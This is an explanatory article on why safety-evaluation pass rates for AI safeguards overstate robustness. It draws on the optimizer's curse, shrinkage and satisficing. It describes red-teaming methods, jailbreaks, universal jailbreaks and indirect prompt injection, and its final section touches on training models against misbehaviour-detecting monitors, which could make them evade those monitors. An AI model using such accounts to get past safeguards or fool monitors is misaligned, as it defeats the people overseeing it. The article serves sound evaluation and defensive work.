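# How repeated testing inflates safeguard pass rates: adaptive data analysis and the optimizer's curse

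## Safeguards, pass rates and what a single test can show

Companies that release powerful AI models usually add safeguards, which are technical measures meant to stop users from getting harmful information or harmful actions out of the model. Before release, the developer runs a set of attacks against the protected model. The pass rate is the share of those attacks that fail. It appears in published safety reports and helps the developer decide whether to release the model. But a developer usually builds more than one version of its safeguards. It tests a version, fixes what went wrong and tests again, often on the same attacks, until a version does well enough to ship.

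Statisticians have studied this pattern for decades, mostly without AI in mind. They use the term "optimizer's curse" for the tendency of the option with the best estimate to turn out worse than estimated, even when every estimate is unbiased. Adaptive data analysis is the study of what happens when people use earlier results on a dataset to choose their next test on the same data. Both are relevant to how much a shipped safeguard's pass rate overstates its true robustness, meaning its performance against the attempts it will meet in use. The size of that overstatement is hard to interpret without knowing what one honest test of one version can establish.

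### What gets tested

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a plausible set of layered safeguards for a hypothetical developer. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. A separate classifier blocks harmful requests before they reach the model, and another checks the model's answers before the user sees them. The developer bans users who repeatedly make suspicious requests, and identity checks make it hard for them to return under a new account. When somebody finds a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the safeguards), the developer adds it to the training data and updates the models, in this example every 24 hours.

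A safeguard configuration is one complete version of these protections, with its training, filters, thresholds and instructions fixed. Even a small change to the output classifier's blocking threshold creates a new configuration, although the underlying model is the same. Developers have good reason to adjust such settings, because a filter strict enough to stop every attack would also block many chemistry students and security engineers. Anthropic adjusted the safeguards of its model Fable 5.1 to block fewer legitimate uses than those of Fable 5 had at launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a change in the other direction. The nonprofit SecureBio found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, while the share of benign requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. Developers can balance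 these two rates in many ways, and each setting they try is another configuration to score.

Scoring a safeguard requires a test set, which is a fixed collection of prompts or attacks, and a rule for deciding which outputs count as harmful. The failure rate is the share of attempts in which the safeguard lets a harmful output through, and the pass rate is one minus this. OpenAI, for example, had attacker models write prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity that were designed to break its earlier models, then tested how often Astra refused them. It reported a refusal rate of 91.5% for Astra on the cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran the fixed jailbreak prompts on the model alone, without the classifiers that guard it in production, so these scores cover only one layer of the configuration and probably understate how well the whole blocks harmful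 outputs.

### The development loop

Suppose a team starts with refusal training and an output filter, runs 520 attack prompts and gets 31 harmful outputs. Someone reads all 31 and finds that 19 came from requests framed as fiction and 12 from dangerous questions split over several turns. The team adds fictional framings to the training data, tightens the filter and runs the same 520 prompts again. This time there are nine harmful outputs, which someone also reads.

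The numbers are invented, but the steps are ordinary practice. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes the core of this process at Google DeepMind, where the developer tries to misuse its own protected model and strengthens the protections if it succeeds. For Astra, OpenAI reran old jailbreaks, tried systematic variations on them and searched automatically for new ones. The search found more jailbreaks that got help with writing software exploits. OpenAI added mitigations and kept testing them against new and adapted attacks. The tests change too. OpenAI built some of its benchmarks around conversations that its existing models were handling badly, so it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to keep reassessing safeguards after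 release, since new jailbreaks can weaken a safeguard that was adequate when it shipped.

All this is good engineering, and a developer who ignored a known failure would deserve blame. But the same prompts are now used both to find failures and to measure how well the safeguards work. People who design these evaluations know about this problem. In the example safety case, the developer may train on queries from its red team (the people it pays to attack the safeguards) only through the routine patching that will also run after release. This restriction is meant to keep the safeguards from overfitting to that team's strategies. Shah and colleagues want the red team to be separate from the people who build the mitigations, so that the two groups don't share blind spots. OpenAI took half of its fixed jailbreak prompts from an attacker model that had supplied no training data.

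### Two meanings of robustness

A pass rate most directly measures how often, on average, an attacker would get a harmful output across a stated distribution of attempts, such as the prompts that a particular attacker model writes. But people who call a safeguard robust often mean that a determined attacker would need a great deal of effort to beat it.

Two safeguards with the same 99% pass rate can give an attacker very different chances of success. If every attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker who tries 100 times gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The pass rate is also 99% if 1% of the test prompts use a trick that works every time and nothing else works. In that case, an attacker who doesn't know the trick can keep failing indefinitely, while one who knows it succeeds on the first try. A trick that works across many different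 forbidden requests is called a universal jailbreak. OpenAI expects that some will exist for any model based on deep learning, and its stated aim is to make finding one slow and costly.

Clymer and colleagues show how a developer could directly measure the effort needed to evade its safeguards. Experts on the threat write a representative set of harmful requests. Each red-teamer tries to get them answered, in any order and any wording, and a grader scores every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be without safeguards). For each red-teamer, the developer plots requests fulfilled against time spent on evasion. A curve that stays flat for weeks means the safeguards are working, while a steep early climb means the red-teamer has found a way around them. Because bans would keep interrupting this work, the developer lets the red-teamer continue after each one and adds a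 separate team's estimate of the time needed to get around it.

From the pooled curves comes a quantity E(r), the time it takes to evade the safeguards for r requests. (Strictly it is a random variable, since attackers differ.) An attacker who would make Q requests a day with an unprotected model needs r/Q days for r requests, and with safeguards needs r/Q + E(r). The chance of causing harm that the attacker would have reached at the earlier time now arrives only at the later one:

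p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

If Q is 5 requests a day, a plan that needs 50 requests takes ten days with the unprotected model. If evading the safeguards adds thirty days, the same plan takes forty, and some people will give up before then. The paper uses a hypothetical developer and illustrative curves, so these figures don't measure a real safeguard. They do show that a claim about effort needs a unit of time and a stated kind of attacker, which a percentage doesn't provide.

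Published effort results are usually cruder. ITPro quoted Anthropic as telling reporters that an outside bug bounty on Fable 5 had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. That result can't be converted into a failure rate, and Shah and colleagues caution that a real attacker may put in much more effort than the developer did. Some tests fall between the two meanings because they measure a success rate within a fixed number of attempts. The security firm Gray Swan tested indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read. With 15 attempts per scenario, it estimated an attack success rate of 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

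Trials also have to be counted differently in effort tests. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the reply to the last, has run one trial. Counting each probe as an independent trial would inflate the sample size a hundredfold. The calculations that follow therefore concern the average failure rate on a fixed set of prompts.

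### One configuration, tested once

A single test draws n prompts at random from some distribution, runs each once on a fixed configuration, and counts the failures. The observed failure rate p̂ is only an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger population of questions that nobody has written down, and the aim is to estimate the average over that population. Yet most of the literature reports scores as if they were exact, according to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such statistics.

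The usual measure of the noise is the standard error of a proportion:

SE = √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

The true rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of the estimate about 95% of the time. Twenty failures in 400 prompts give an observed rate of 5% and a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 2.9% to 7.1%. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many prompts.

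Comparing two versions is harder still, and the development loop consists of such comparisons. Kaur simulated a safeguard whose true failure rate drops from 1% to 0.5%. With 520 prompts per version, a standard significance test detects the improvement only 22.6% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes roughly 3,700 prompts per version. These figures are somewhat pessimistic for a team that runs both versions on the same prompts. Miller shows that analysing the difference prompt by prompt removes some of the noise, provided the two versions tend to fail on the same prompts.

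At zero failures the formula breaks down, since it gives a standard error of exactly zero. A better approach is to ask which true failure rates would make a clean result surprising. A safeguard with failure rate p gets through n independent prompts without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives an upper bound at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

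The approximation is called the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used test set, Kaur puts the exact bound at 0.57%, or one failure in 174 attempts.

That sounds reassuring until one runs the calculation the other way. A safeguard that fails once in every 1,000 attempts will produce a clean sheet on 520 prompts 59% of the time. There is no contradiction here, because 0.1% lies comfortably below the bound. But over a million such attempts it would let through about a thousand harmful outputs. Kaur's figures for the chance of a clean sheet at other rates and sizes are these:

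| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

Kaur does not conclude that such tests are worthless, because, as the top row of the table shows, a test with no failures is real evidence when the failure rates being compared are relatively high. A safeguard that fails 0.5% of the time is nearly 14 times as likely to pass all 520 prompts as one that fails 1% of the time. If both rates are ten times lower, the ratio falls to 1.3, which should hardly change anybody's mind. So whether 520 prompts are enough depends on how rare failures must be for the developer to accept them.

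### Near-duplicate prompts

These formulas also assume that the prompts are independent, and in real test sets they often are not. Authors write a few dozen templates and fill them in, or paraphrase one request many times over. If a safeguard fails on one member of such a family, it will probably fail on others, so each further member adds less information than a new prompt would. The standard correction is the design effect,

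1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the average size of a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it (0 if the members behave independently, 1 if they all pass or fail together). Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, and 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. The bound after a clean sheet then rises from 0.57% to roughly 1.9%. This is a rough figure, and Kaur recommends modelling the dependence directly when it is large. Clustering can be much worse than in this example. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one, which amounts to a design effect of about nine.

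Repeated sampling of one prompt raises the same problem. Kaur's example is Claude 2, a 2023 model for which Anthropic reported harmful responses on 4 of 328 held-out prompts. The 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not publish the total number that were harmful. For one of the four prompts, about half the responses were. The rate per response matters to users because they receive individual responses, but it can't be calculated from the published numbers.

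### The fortieth configuration

Even a careful calculation of this kind bounds the failure rate only for prompts like those in the test, and real attackers may send something quite different. It also assumes that the team settled on a configuration before running it on prompts that had played no part in building or choosing it. Suppose instead that the team has tried forty configurations on the same 520 prompts. It read every failure of the first thirty-nine, repaired what it could, and is about to ship the fortieth because it had no failures. The formula still gives 0.57%, but its assumption no longer holds, because the team used the prompts both to build this configuration and to choose it.

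## The optimizer's curse: why the best of many scores is too high

Choosing the best of forty configurations can inflate its score even without any repairs. If the team had written all forty before running any tests, the best score would still probably be higher than that configuration's true pass rate. This case comes first because its mathematics is easier and because the same problem affects teams that also repair failures.

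### How choosing biases an unbiased estimate

James Smith and Robert Winkler, decision analysts at Duke University, named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). They considered an executive who pays for a study of several investments and chooses the one with the highest estimated value. The executive will be disappointed on average even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors would average zero over many repetitions of the study. An option can rank first because it is good or because the error in its estimate is favourable, so top-ranked options have more than their share of favourable errors.

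For a safeguard, the value of an option is its true pass rate, taken over all the prompts that the test set is meant to represent. Write μᵢ for the true pass rate of configuration i and Vᵢ for the pass rate it shows in the test. Let c be the configuration that the team chooses, because it shows the highest pass rate, and let b be the one that is truly best. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof that takes one line:

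V_c − μ_c ≥ V_c − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b

The first step holds because no configuration has a higher true rate than b, and the second because no configuration shows a higher rate than c. Now average over all the test sets the team might have drawn. Configuration b is the same whatever the test shows, so V_b is an ordinary unbiased estimate and the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side must therefore average zero or more:

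E[V_c] ≥ E[μ_c]

The two sides are equal only if a truly best configuration always has the highest observed score. The proof doesn't assume that the errors are independent or follow a particular distribution. It also works for failure rates with the signs reversed, so the lowest observed failure rate is on average too low. The proof doesn't give the size of the gap, which could be trivial or most of the reported improvement.

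The name recalls the winner's curse in auctions. When several companies bid for an oil field that is worth about the same to all of them, the highest bid tends to come from the company that most overestimated its value. A reader of Gelman's *The optimizer's curse* (2026) raises the reverse case, in which the lowest bidder for a building contract has probably underestimated the costs, and Gelman agrees that the mathematical structure is similar. But in an auction the estimates belong to rival bidders, and a sensible bidder can offer less than its own estimate, whereas in the optimizer's curse one decision-maker holds all the estimates and picks among them. Statisticians now often use "winner's curse" for this case too, as do most recent papers on AI evaluation.

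### Twenty configurations, all equally good

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options have the same true value, and their estimates are independent and normally distributed around it. The highest estimate is on average 0.85 standard deviations too high. The figure is 0.56 for two options, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, quotes a textbook figure of about 2 for thirty options.

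To see what this means for a safeguard, suppose a team prepares 20 configurations and each of them truly fails on 5% of attempts. It scores each one on 200 prompts, and the errors are independent. A single configuration will have 10 failures on average, with a standard error of 1.54 percentage points. The number of failures follows a binomial distribution, so one can calculate the average for the best of the 20 exactly. The chance that the best has more than k failures is the chance that all 20 do:

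P(best > k) = P(X > k)²⁰

Adding this up over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives the expected number of failures for the best configuration, which is 4.72. The team would therefore report a failure rate of about 2.4% on average for a safeguard that fails 5% of the time. It would believe its work had halved the failure rate, even though all 20 configurations are equally good.

The normal approximation gives a gap of 1.87 standard errors, or 2.9 points, while the exact gap is 2.6. The approximation is too high because a count of failures can't fall as far below 10 as it can rise above it. It is still good enough to show how the gap changes under different conditions.

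An error bar around the winner's score offers little protection, because the usual intervals are designed for one configuration picked in advance, not the best of 20. When applied to the winner, a 95% interval from the standard-error formula misses the true 5% in 72% of such searches. For a configuration picked in advance, the same interval misses about 7% of the time, slightly more than it should because the formula is rough when failures are few. An exact binomial interval handles small counts better, but for the winner it still misses in 17% of searches.

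### What makes the gap larger or smaller

The gap depends first on how many configurations the team tries and how many prompts it uses. The table gives the best configuration's average measured failure rate, assuming that every configuration has a true failure rate of 5% and that the errors are independent.

| Configurations tried | 200 prompts | 800 prompts | 3,200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.3% | 4.1% | 4.6% |
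| 20 | 2.4% | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 3.2% | 4.1% |

Going from 20 configurations to 100 widens the gap by less than a point, even on the smallest test, because the luckier a score is, the rarer it is. Test size matters more. Quadrupling the number of prompts roughly halves the gap, just as it halves the width of an ordinary error bar.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, found gaps of roughly similar size on real leaderboards, which rank language models by their scores on shared tasks. To estimate how far a leader's score was too high, they drew a smaller random sample of the benchmark's tasks, found the top model on that sample, and subtracted its score on the full benchmark from its score on the sample. They repeated this thousands of times, averaged the differences, and scaled the average down to match the full number of tasks. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimates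 ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. The largest came from a benchmark with only 50 tasks and 81 models. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks, the estimate for the two tied leaders was about 0.9 points. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

The same researchers checked their correction by ranking the models on one half of the tasks and scoring them again on the other half. The leader's score was off by 2.38 points on average before the correction and by 0.73 after it. The gap is larger on half a benchmark than on a whole one, so these errors overstate those on the full leaderboards. They warn that the correction covers only luck in which tasks were sampled. It doesn't cover a developer that submits a model, looks at the score and adapts.

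### Real differences between configurations

Twenty equally good configurations are the worst case, and a developer may fairly object that its own are not equally good. If one configuration is far better than the rest, it will nearly always win, and it won't need luck to do so.

Smith and Winkler calculated how quickly the gap closes, but their published figures were wrong because of a mistake in the simulation. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, supplied new ones. They take three options and space the true values evenly, measuring the spacing in standard deviations of the estimates:

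| Spacing between true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The 2006 paper gave 0.22 for a spacing of one standard deviation and 0.05 for a spacing of two, which makes the curse seem to fade much faster than it does. On 200 prompts, one standard deviation is about 1.5 points, so three configurations with true failure rates of 3.5%, 5% and 6.5% are spaced about one standard deviation apart. They would still give a gap of roughly 0.8 points, compared with 1.3 if all three failed 5% of the time.

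Differences like these also make it worthwhile to choose among the candidates. Gelman stresses that the optimizer isn't making bad decisions. Choosing the configuration with the best score is usually right if the tests were equally large and nothing else distinguishes the candidates. The developer's mistake is to then report the winning score as if it were an ordinary measurement.

### Errors that the configurations share

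The calculations above also assumed independent errors, which is rarely true for safeguards because a team normally runs every configuration on the same prompts. If the test set happens to contain few attacks of a kind that all the configurations handle badly, every score will be too high.

Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect of correlated errors with two options of equal value, whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the chosen option's estimate is too high 75% of the time, because that is how often at least one of the two is too high. If the errors are perfectly correlated, both estimates are too high or both are too low, so the chosen option's estimate is too high only half the time, the same as if there had been no choice.

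A simple model gives the size of the effect. Let σ be the standard error of each score and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two configurations. Split each error into a shared part Z and a private part εᵢ, all independent standard normal variables:

errorᵢ = σ(√ρ · Z + √(1 − ρ) · εᵢ)

The shared part moves every score by the same amount, so it can't affect which configuration wins, and it averages zero. The expected gap therefore comes only from the private parts. Their standard deviation is σ√(1 − ρ), so correlation shrinks the expected gap by a factor of √(1 − ρ). For 20 equal configurations on 200 prompts, the normal approximation gives a gap of 2.9 points with no correlation, 2.0 with a correlation of 0.5, and 0.9 with a correlation of 0.9.

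Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured how alike the versions that a developer tries are, using related language models that share a base model. In 12 such families on a public leaderboard, the average correlation between scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.86. They also calculated how large a lead would count as significant after a search over 27 variants, the number that Meta privately tested on the platform Chatbot Arena before one release. Depending on how alike the variants were, the required lead was the same as for 5 to 19 independent tries.

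The correlation also depends on what counts as a new test. In one family of five models that Yang and Chen trained themselves, it was 0.46 if a new test meant fresh questions from the same subjects, and 0.92 if it meant fresh subjects for the larger of the two benchmarks. By the formula above, the gap from choosing would be 73% of the size it would have if the scores were independent in the first case, and 28% in the second. A safeguard team faces the same ambiguity, because its next test could contain new wordings of familiar attacks or new types of attack. These correlations come from general benchmarks, and those between safeguard configurations may be higher or lower. Two versions that differ only in a filter threshold will give the same result on nearly every prompt, but two whose filters work on different principles may not.

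High correlation between the configurations' scores reduces the error that comes from choosing the best one, but the error they share stays in the winning score. If an easy test set helped all of a team's configurations, the team would report a rate that is too low, and comparing the configurations with one another wouldn't reveal it.

### Shrinkage: mixing the score with a prior expectation

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as a noisy measurement and combine it with what one expected beforehand. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it moves surprising scores back toward the expectation.

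Suppose that before testing, a developer believes the true failure rate θ of a configuration is normally distributed around μ₀ with standard deviation τ. The test gives an observed rate p̂, normally distributed around θ with standard error σ. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each possible θ after the test is proportional to

exp( −(θ − μ₀)² / 2τ² ) × exp( −(p̂ − θ)² / 2σ² )

Multiplying out the squares and collecting the terms in θ shows that this is again a normal distribution. Its mean is

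θ̂ = w·p̂ + (1 − w)·μ₀, with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The weight w on the test result is large if the developer was unsure beforehand or the test is precise. With a prior mean of 5%, a prior standard deviation of 1 point and the standard error of 1.54 points from 200 prompts, w is 1 / (1 + 2.37), or about 0.30. An observed rate of 2.4% then gives an estimate of 5 − 0.30 × 2.6, or about 4.2%, which reduces the apparent improvement from 2.6 points to about 0.8.

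The formula doesn't contain the number of configurations, even though testing more of them makes the best score more misleading. An ordinary score is unbiased when averaged over many possible test sets with the true rate fixed. A shrunken estimate is right on average given the scores the team has actually seen. The team picks the winner from those same scores, so knowing which configuration won adds no information. Suppose the true failure rates of 20 configurations vary around 5% with a standard deviation of 1 point. In the normal approximation, the configuration with the best score would show a failure rate of about 1.6% on average, but its true rate would average about 4.0%. Putting 1.6% into the formula also gives 4.0%. The chosen configuration is better than the average one, but by much less than its score suggests.

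Shrinkage can also change which configuration ranks first. Suppose one shows 2.5% on 200 prompts and another shows 3.0% on 2,000. With the same prior, shrinkage moves the first to about 4.3% and the second only to 3.4%, because the larger test is more reliable. If every test has the same size and every configuration the same prior, shrinkage changes the estimates but not their order.

### Where the prior comes from

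Ben-Haim accepts that the Bayesian method removes the curse but asks where one would get the probability distributions. Several readers of Muehlhauser's post raised the same complaint. One of them pointed out that the corrected values still rest on earlier estimates, so the method could hide old mistakes.

A safeguard team can estimate the prior from the scores of its other configurations, an approach called empirical Bayes. If all the true rates were equal, the 20 scores would differ only by sampling noise, with a standard deviation of about 1.54 points. A wider spread suggests real differences. Suppose the observed standard deviation is 1.84 points. Subtracting the variances, 1.84² − 1.54², leaves about 1, so the estimated standard deviation of the true rates is about 1 point.

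Twenty scores give only a rough estimate of the spread in true rates, however. A 95% interval for the observed spread would run from about 1.4 to 2.7 points, so the true rates could be identical or have a spread of as much as 2.2 points. A score of 2.4% should be adjusted up to 5% if the true rates are identical, but only to about 3.3% if their spread is 2.2 points. The subtraction also assumes independent errors. If the configurations share most of their error, their scores will bunch together, and the team will conclude too readily that the configurations are equally good.

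Past products are another possible source for the prior, provided the developer later tested them on fresh prompts. Without such tests, the record consists of winning scores, and a prior built from them has the same bias it is meant to correct. If that bias lowered the prior mean from 5% to 3%, with the same spread of 1 point, the observed 2.4% would be corrected only to 2.8%.

The estimate can also err in the other direction. If one configuration includes a new kind of filter that really brings failures down to 1%, a prior based on older configurations will pull its estimated failure rate up much too far. The best defence is a larger test, which raises w and makes the prior matter less. Even a doubtful prior is probably better than none, since reporting the raw score amounts to assuming that the true rates could be anything. But a developer that publishes a shrunken pass rate should publish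 the prior with it.

Ben-Haim's own proposal doesn't use probabilities for the true values. He calculates how wrong each estimate could be before the option fell short of a required standard, and prefers the option that tolerates the most error. If the requirement is a failure rate of at most 5%, the configuration with 2.5% on 200 prompts can be wrong by 1.6 standard errors, and the one with 3.0% on 2,000 prompts by 4.1, so the second is again preferred. This method leads to a more cautious choice but doesn't correct the winner's score.

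### Wider intervals and repeated splits

Other methods try to account for the choice using only the test results. The oldest is to widen the confidence intervals until they are all likely to contain their true rates at once. If each of 20 intervals has at most a 0.25% chance of missing its true rate, the chance that any of them misses is at most 5%, whichever configuration the team chooses. But each interval must then extend 3.02 standard errors either way instead of 1.96. On 200 prompts with a true rate near 5%, the margin grows from 3.0 percentage points to 4.7.

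The simple method gives needlessly wide intervals when most of the configurations never had a chance of winning. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, developed a method that assigns less of its allowance for error to clearly inferior options. The winner's interval approaches the ordinary uncorrected one when its score is far above the rest, but stays nearly as wide as the simple method's when many scores are close. The intervals allow for any correlation between the scores, so they suit configurations tested on the same prompts.

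A developer could instead pick the best of the 20 configurations on 100 prompts and then score it on the other 100. This second score is unbiased, but its standard error rises to 2.2 points, and it depends on how the prompts happened to be split.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, repeat the split to reduce that dependence. Their method, SIREN, is for systems whose developers have searched automatically for good instructions or example answers to put in a model's prompt. When the search ends, the developer freezes a shortlist of candidates and randomly divides test items that the search never used into a scoring half and a held-out half. Candidates that score better on the scoring half get more weight. The developer then computes the weighted average of the candidates' scores on the held-out half, repeats the process with new splits (ten in the main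 experiments) and averages the results.

The error bar has to account for two ways a test item can matter. In the held-out half, it changes a candidate's measured performance, and in the scoring half, it changes the weights. SIREN calculates both effects for every item and adds them. It then multiplies each item's total by a random number, sums over the items, and repeats this 2,000 times. The spread of those sums gives the confidence interval without rerunning the search.

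The experiments covered 11 open-weight models on mathematics and law questions, with two search methods and four search budgets. The raw score of the best candidate averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, depending on the subject and the search method. SIREN's averages stayed within 0.2 points of it, but the reference value is the performance of SIREN's own weighted mixture of candidates. Each candidate's weight is proportional to e raised to its score, and because scores lie between 0 and 1, the weights are almost equal. If one of ten candidates scores 30% and the others score 25%, the leader gets 10.5% of the weight. SIREN's estimate at this setting is therefore close to the average of the shortlist, while a developer normally ships the winner.

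Zhang and colleagues address this in a further comparison, which checks each method against how well the rule it describes performs on fresh data. The raw winning score was then off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN by 0.24. So most of the 1 to 3 points came from comparing two ways of deploying the system. The curse probably could not inflate scores much in these experiments, which had more than 1,100 test items and at most ten candidates.

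A developer can change the nearly equal weights to favour the leader more strongly. The mathematical guarantee, however, requires weights that change smoothly with the scores. In simulations with close candidates, intervals meant to cover the true value 95% of the time did so only 89.8% of the time when the method took the top scorer, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% for smooth weights. The guarantee also requires a frozen shortlist and independent test items. If a team reads the failures on the held-out items and adds a new configuration, the guarantee no longer applies. Zhang and colleagues leave this kind of open-ended search to future work.

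### A set of possible winners

The configuration that came first may also not be the best. *The Leaderboard Lottery* (2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, examines this problem using data modelled on a public leaderboard for language models. When the researchers resampled the prompts, the reported winner was truly the best model only 0% to 58% of the time, depending on the task.

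Their answer is to report a set of models that could plausibly be the best, using a technique called multiple comparisons with the best. In a standard version, the analyst draws a new test set of the same size from the original prompts, allowing repeats. All the candidates' results for a prompt stay together, so the errors they share remain in the comparison. The analyst then recalculates the scores and records how far the differences between candidates have moved from their original values. After thousands of draws, the analyst finds a margin large enough to contain all these movements at once in 95% of the draws. Every candidate within that margin of the observed leader stays in the set.

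The truly best candidate is then in the set about 95% of the time, because it can drop out only if a rival beats it by more than the margin through luck. In tests on synthetic data and six simulated leaderboard tasks, the sets contained the best model at least 95% of the time. They were also large, with 8 to 35 models each.

Such a set would usually contain nearly all of the 20 equal configurations. The team could then stop treating the one at 2.4% as a breakthrough and choose among the 20 on other grounds, such as how few legitimate requests each blocks. The team would still lack a trustworthy failure rate for the one it shipped, because the set doesn't correct the candidates' scores. The resampling also starts from a fixed list of candidates, so it can't account for a team that writes its twenty-first configuration after reading how the first twenty failed.

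## Reaching a pass mark: selecting safeguards compared with training on the test

A development team often sets a pass mark, such as no harmful outputs on 520 prompts, and ships the first configuration that reaches it instead of searching for the best one. Economists call this satisficing. It also inflates scores, though not in quite the same way as picking the highest-scoring configuration.

### The satisficer's curse

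*The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) describes how people systematically overvalue an uncertain option whenever they choose it because its estimate clears a threshold. Marks calls this the most general of the three curses because it requires neither rival bidders, as in an auction, nor a comparison between options. Even a developer that builds one configuration, tests it once and publishes the result only if it passes will overstate the pass rate on average.

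To see why, let μ be the configuration's true pass rate, V its unbiased score and t the pass mark. Then

E[V | V ≥ t] ≥ E[V] = μ

because leaving out the low scores can only raise the average of the rest. The size of the gap depends on how hard the mark is to reach. The table assumes safeguards that all truly fail on 5% of attempts, each tested on 200 prompts.

| Pass mark | Chance that a configuration passes | Average failure rate shown by those that pass |
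|---|---|---|
| At most 10 failures (5%) | 58% | 4.0% |
| At most 8 failures (4%) | 33% | 3.3% |
| At most 6 failures (3%) | 12% | 2.6% |
| At most 4 failures (2%) | 2.6% | 1.8% |

If the test results are independent, the last column doesn't depend on how many configurations the team has tried. The first configuration to reach the 2% mark will show about 1.8% on average, whether it is the second or the fiftieth. Trying more configurations only makes it more likely that one will reach the mark.

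Scientists who report only statistically significant effects have the same problem. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) explains that this practice leads to overestimates, which are worst in studies with low power, meaning a small chance of detecting the effect. When power is below 50%, ordinary confidence intervals for the reported effects also contain the truth too rarely. The bottom row of the table is an extreme case. Four failures in 200 give a standard 95% interval with an upper limit of 3.9%, and fewer failures give a lower upper limit, so the interval for every configuration that passes misses the true 5%. A stricter pass mark keeps out more bad safeguards, but it makes the scores of those that pass less believable.

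No mark is stricter than a clean sheet. On 520 prompts, a safeguard that fails on 1% of attempts gets one only 0.54% of the time. If a team tries 100 such configurations and their results are independent, the chance that at least one gets a clean sheet is

1 − (1 − 0.0054)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 42%

The usual calculation would then put that configuration's failure rate below 0.57% with 95% confidence, although the true rate is 1%. Testing all the configurations on the same prompts would lower the 42%, to as little as 0.5% if their results were identical.

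The 42% figure also depends on all 100 configurations being equally bad, so that any pass is luck. Suppose instead that one configuration in ten fails on only 0.1% of attempts. Each of these has a 59% chance of getting through the test with no failures, about 110 times the chance for a configuration that fails on 1%. A configuration with no failures then has a 92% chance of being one of the good ones, or 53% if only one in 100 is that good. How strongly a pass indicates a good safeguard therefore depends heavily on how many of the candidates were good.

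### Discarding failures and drawing again

In March 2025 the AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott used this kind of reasoning to argue against the common suspicion that using a test to reject systems is only a gentler way of training them on it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a later post about whether to train AI models against the tools that detect their misbehaviour, restates the argument. MacDermott was writing about whether AI systems have the goals their developers intended, but the same arithmetic applies to whether safeguards are robust.

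Suppose that 10% of a team's ideas for a safeguard work. The team has a test that 90% of working safeguards pass and 90% of the others fail. Out of 100 ideas, ten work and nine of those pass. Ninety don't work, and nine of those pass too. So if the team builds safeguards from randomly chosen ideas until one passes, that safeguard has a 50% chance of working.

Now suppose the test is easy to evade, so that a small change to any bad safeguard would get it through. If the team trains its safeguard to pass, training will probably find that change. Nearly every safeguard then passes, good or bad, so the chance that the trained safeguard works is back to about 10%. MacDermott doesn't present this half of the argument as a theorem, because nobody can be sure which changes training will make.

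In MacDermott's illustration, Alice and Bob each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice stops people in the street and asks each to translate a sentence, and the first who manages it probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster that offers the prize for translating the sentence. Anyone who walks past can look up the translation, so the winner is no more likely to speak French than anyone else in the street.

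The 50% stays the same however long the team has to search. Each try produces a working safeguard that passes with probability 0.09, and a pass of either kind with probability 0.18. For the first pass to come at try k, the k − 1 earlier tries must all have failed, so

P(works | first pass at try k) = (0.82ᵏ⁻¹ × 0.09) / (0.82ᵏ⁻¹ × 0.18) = 1/2

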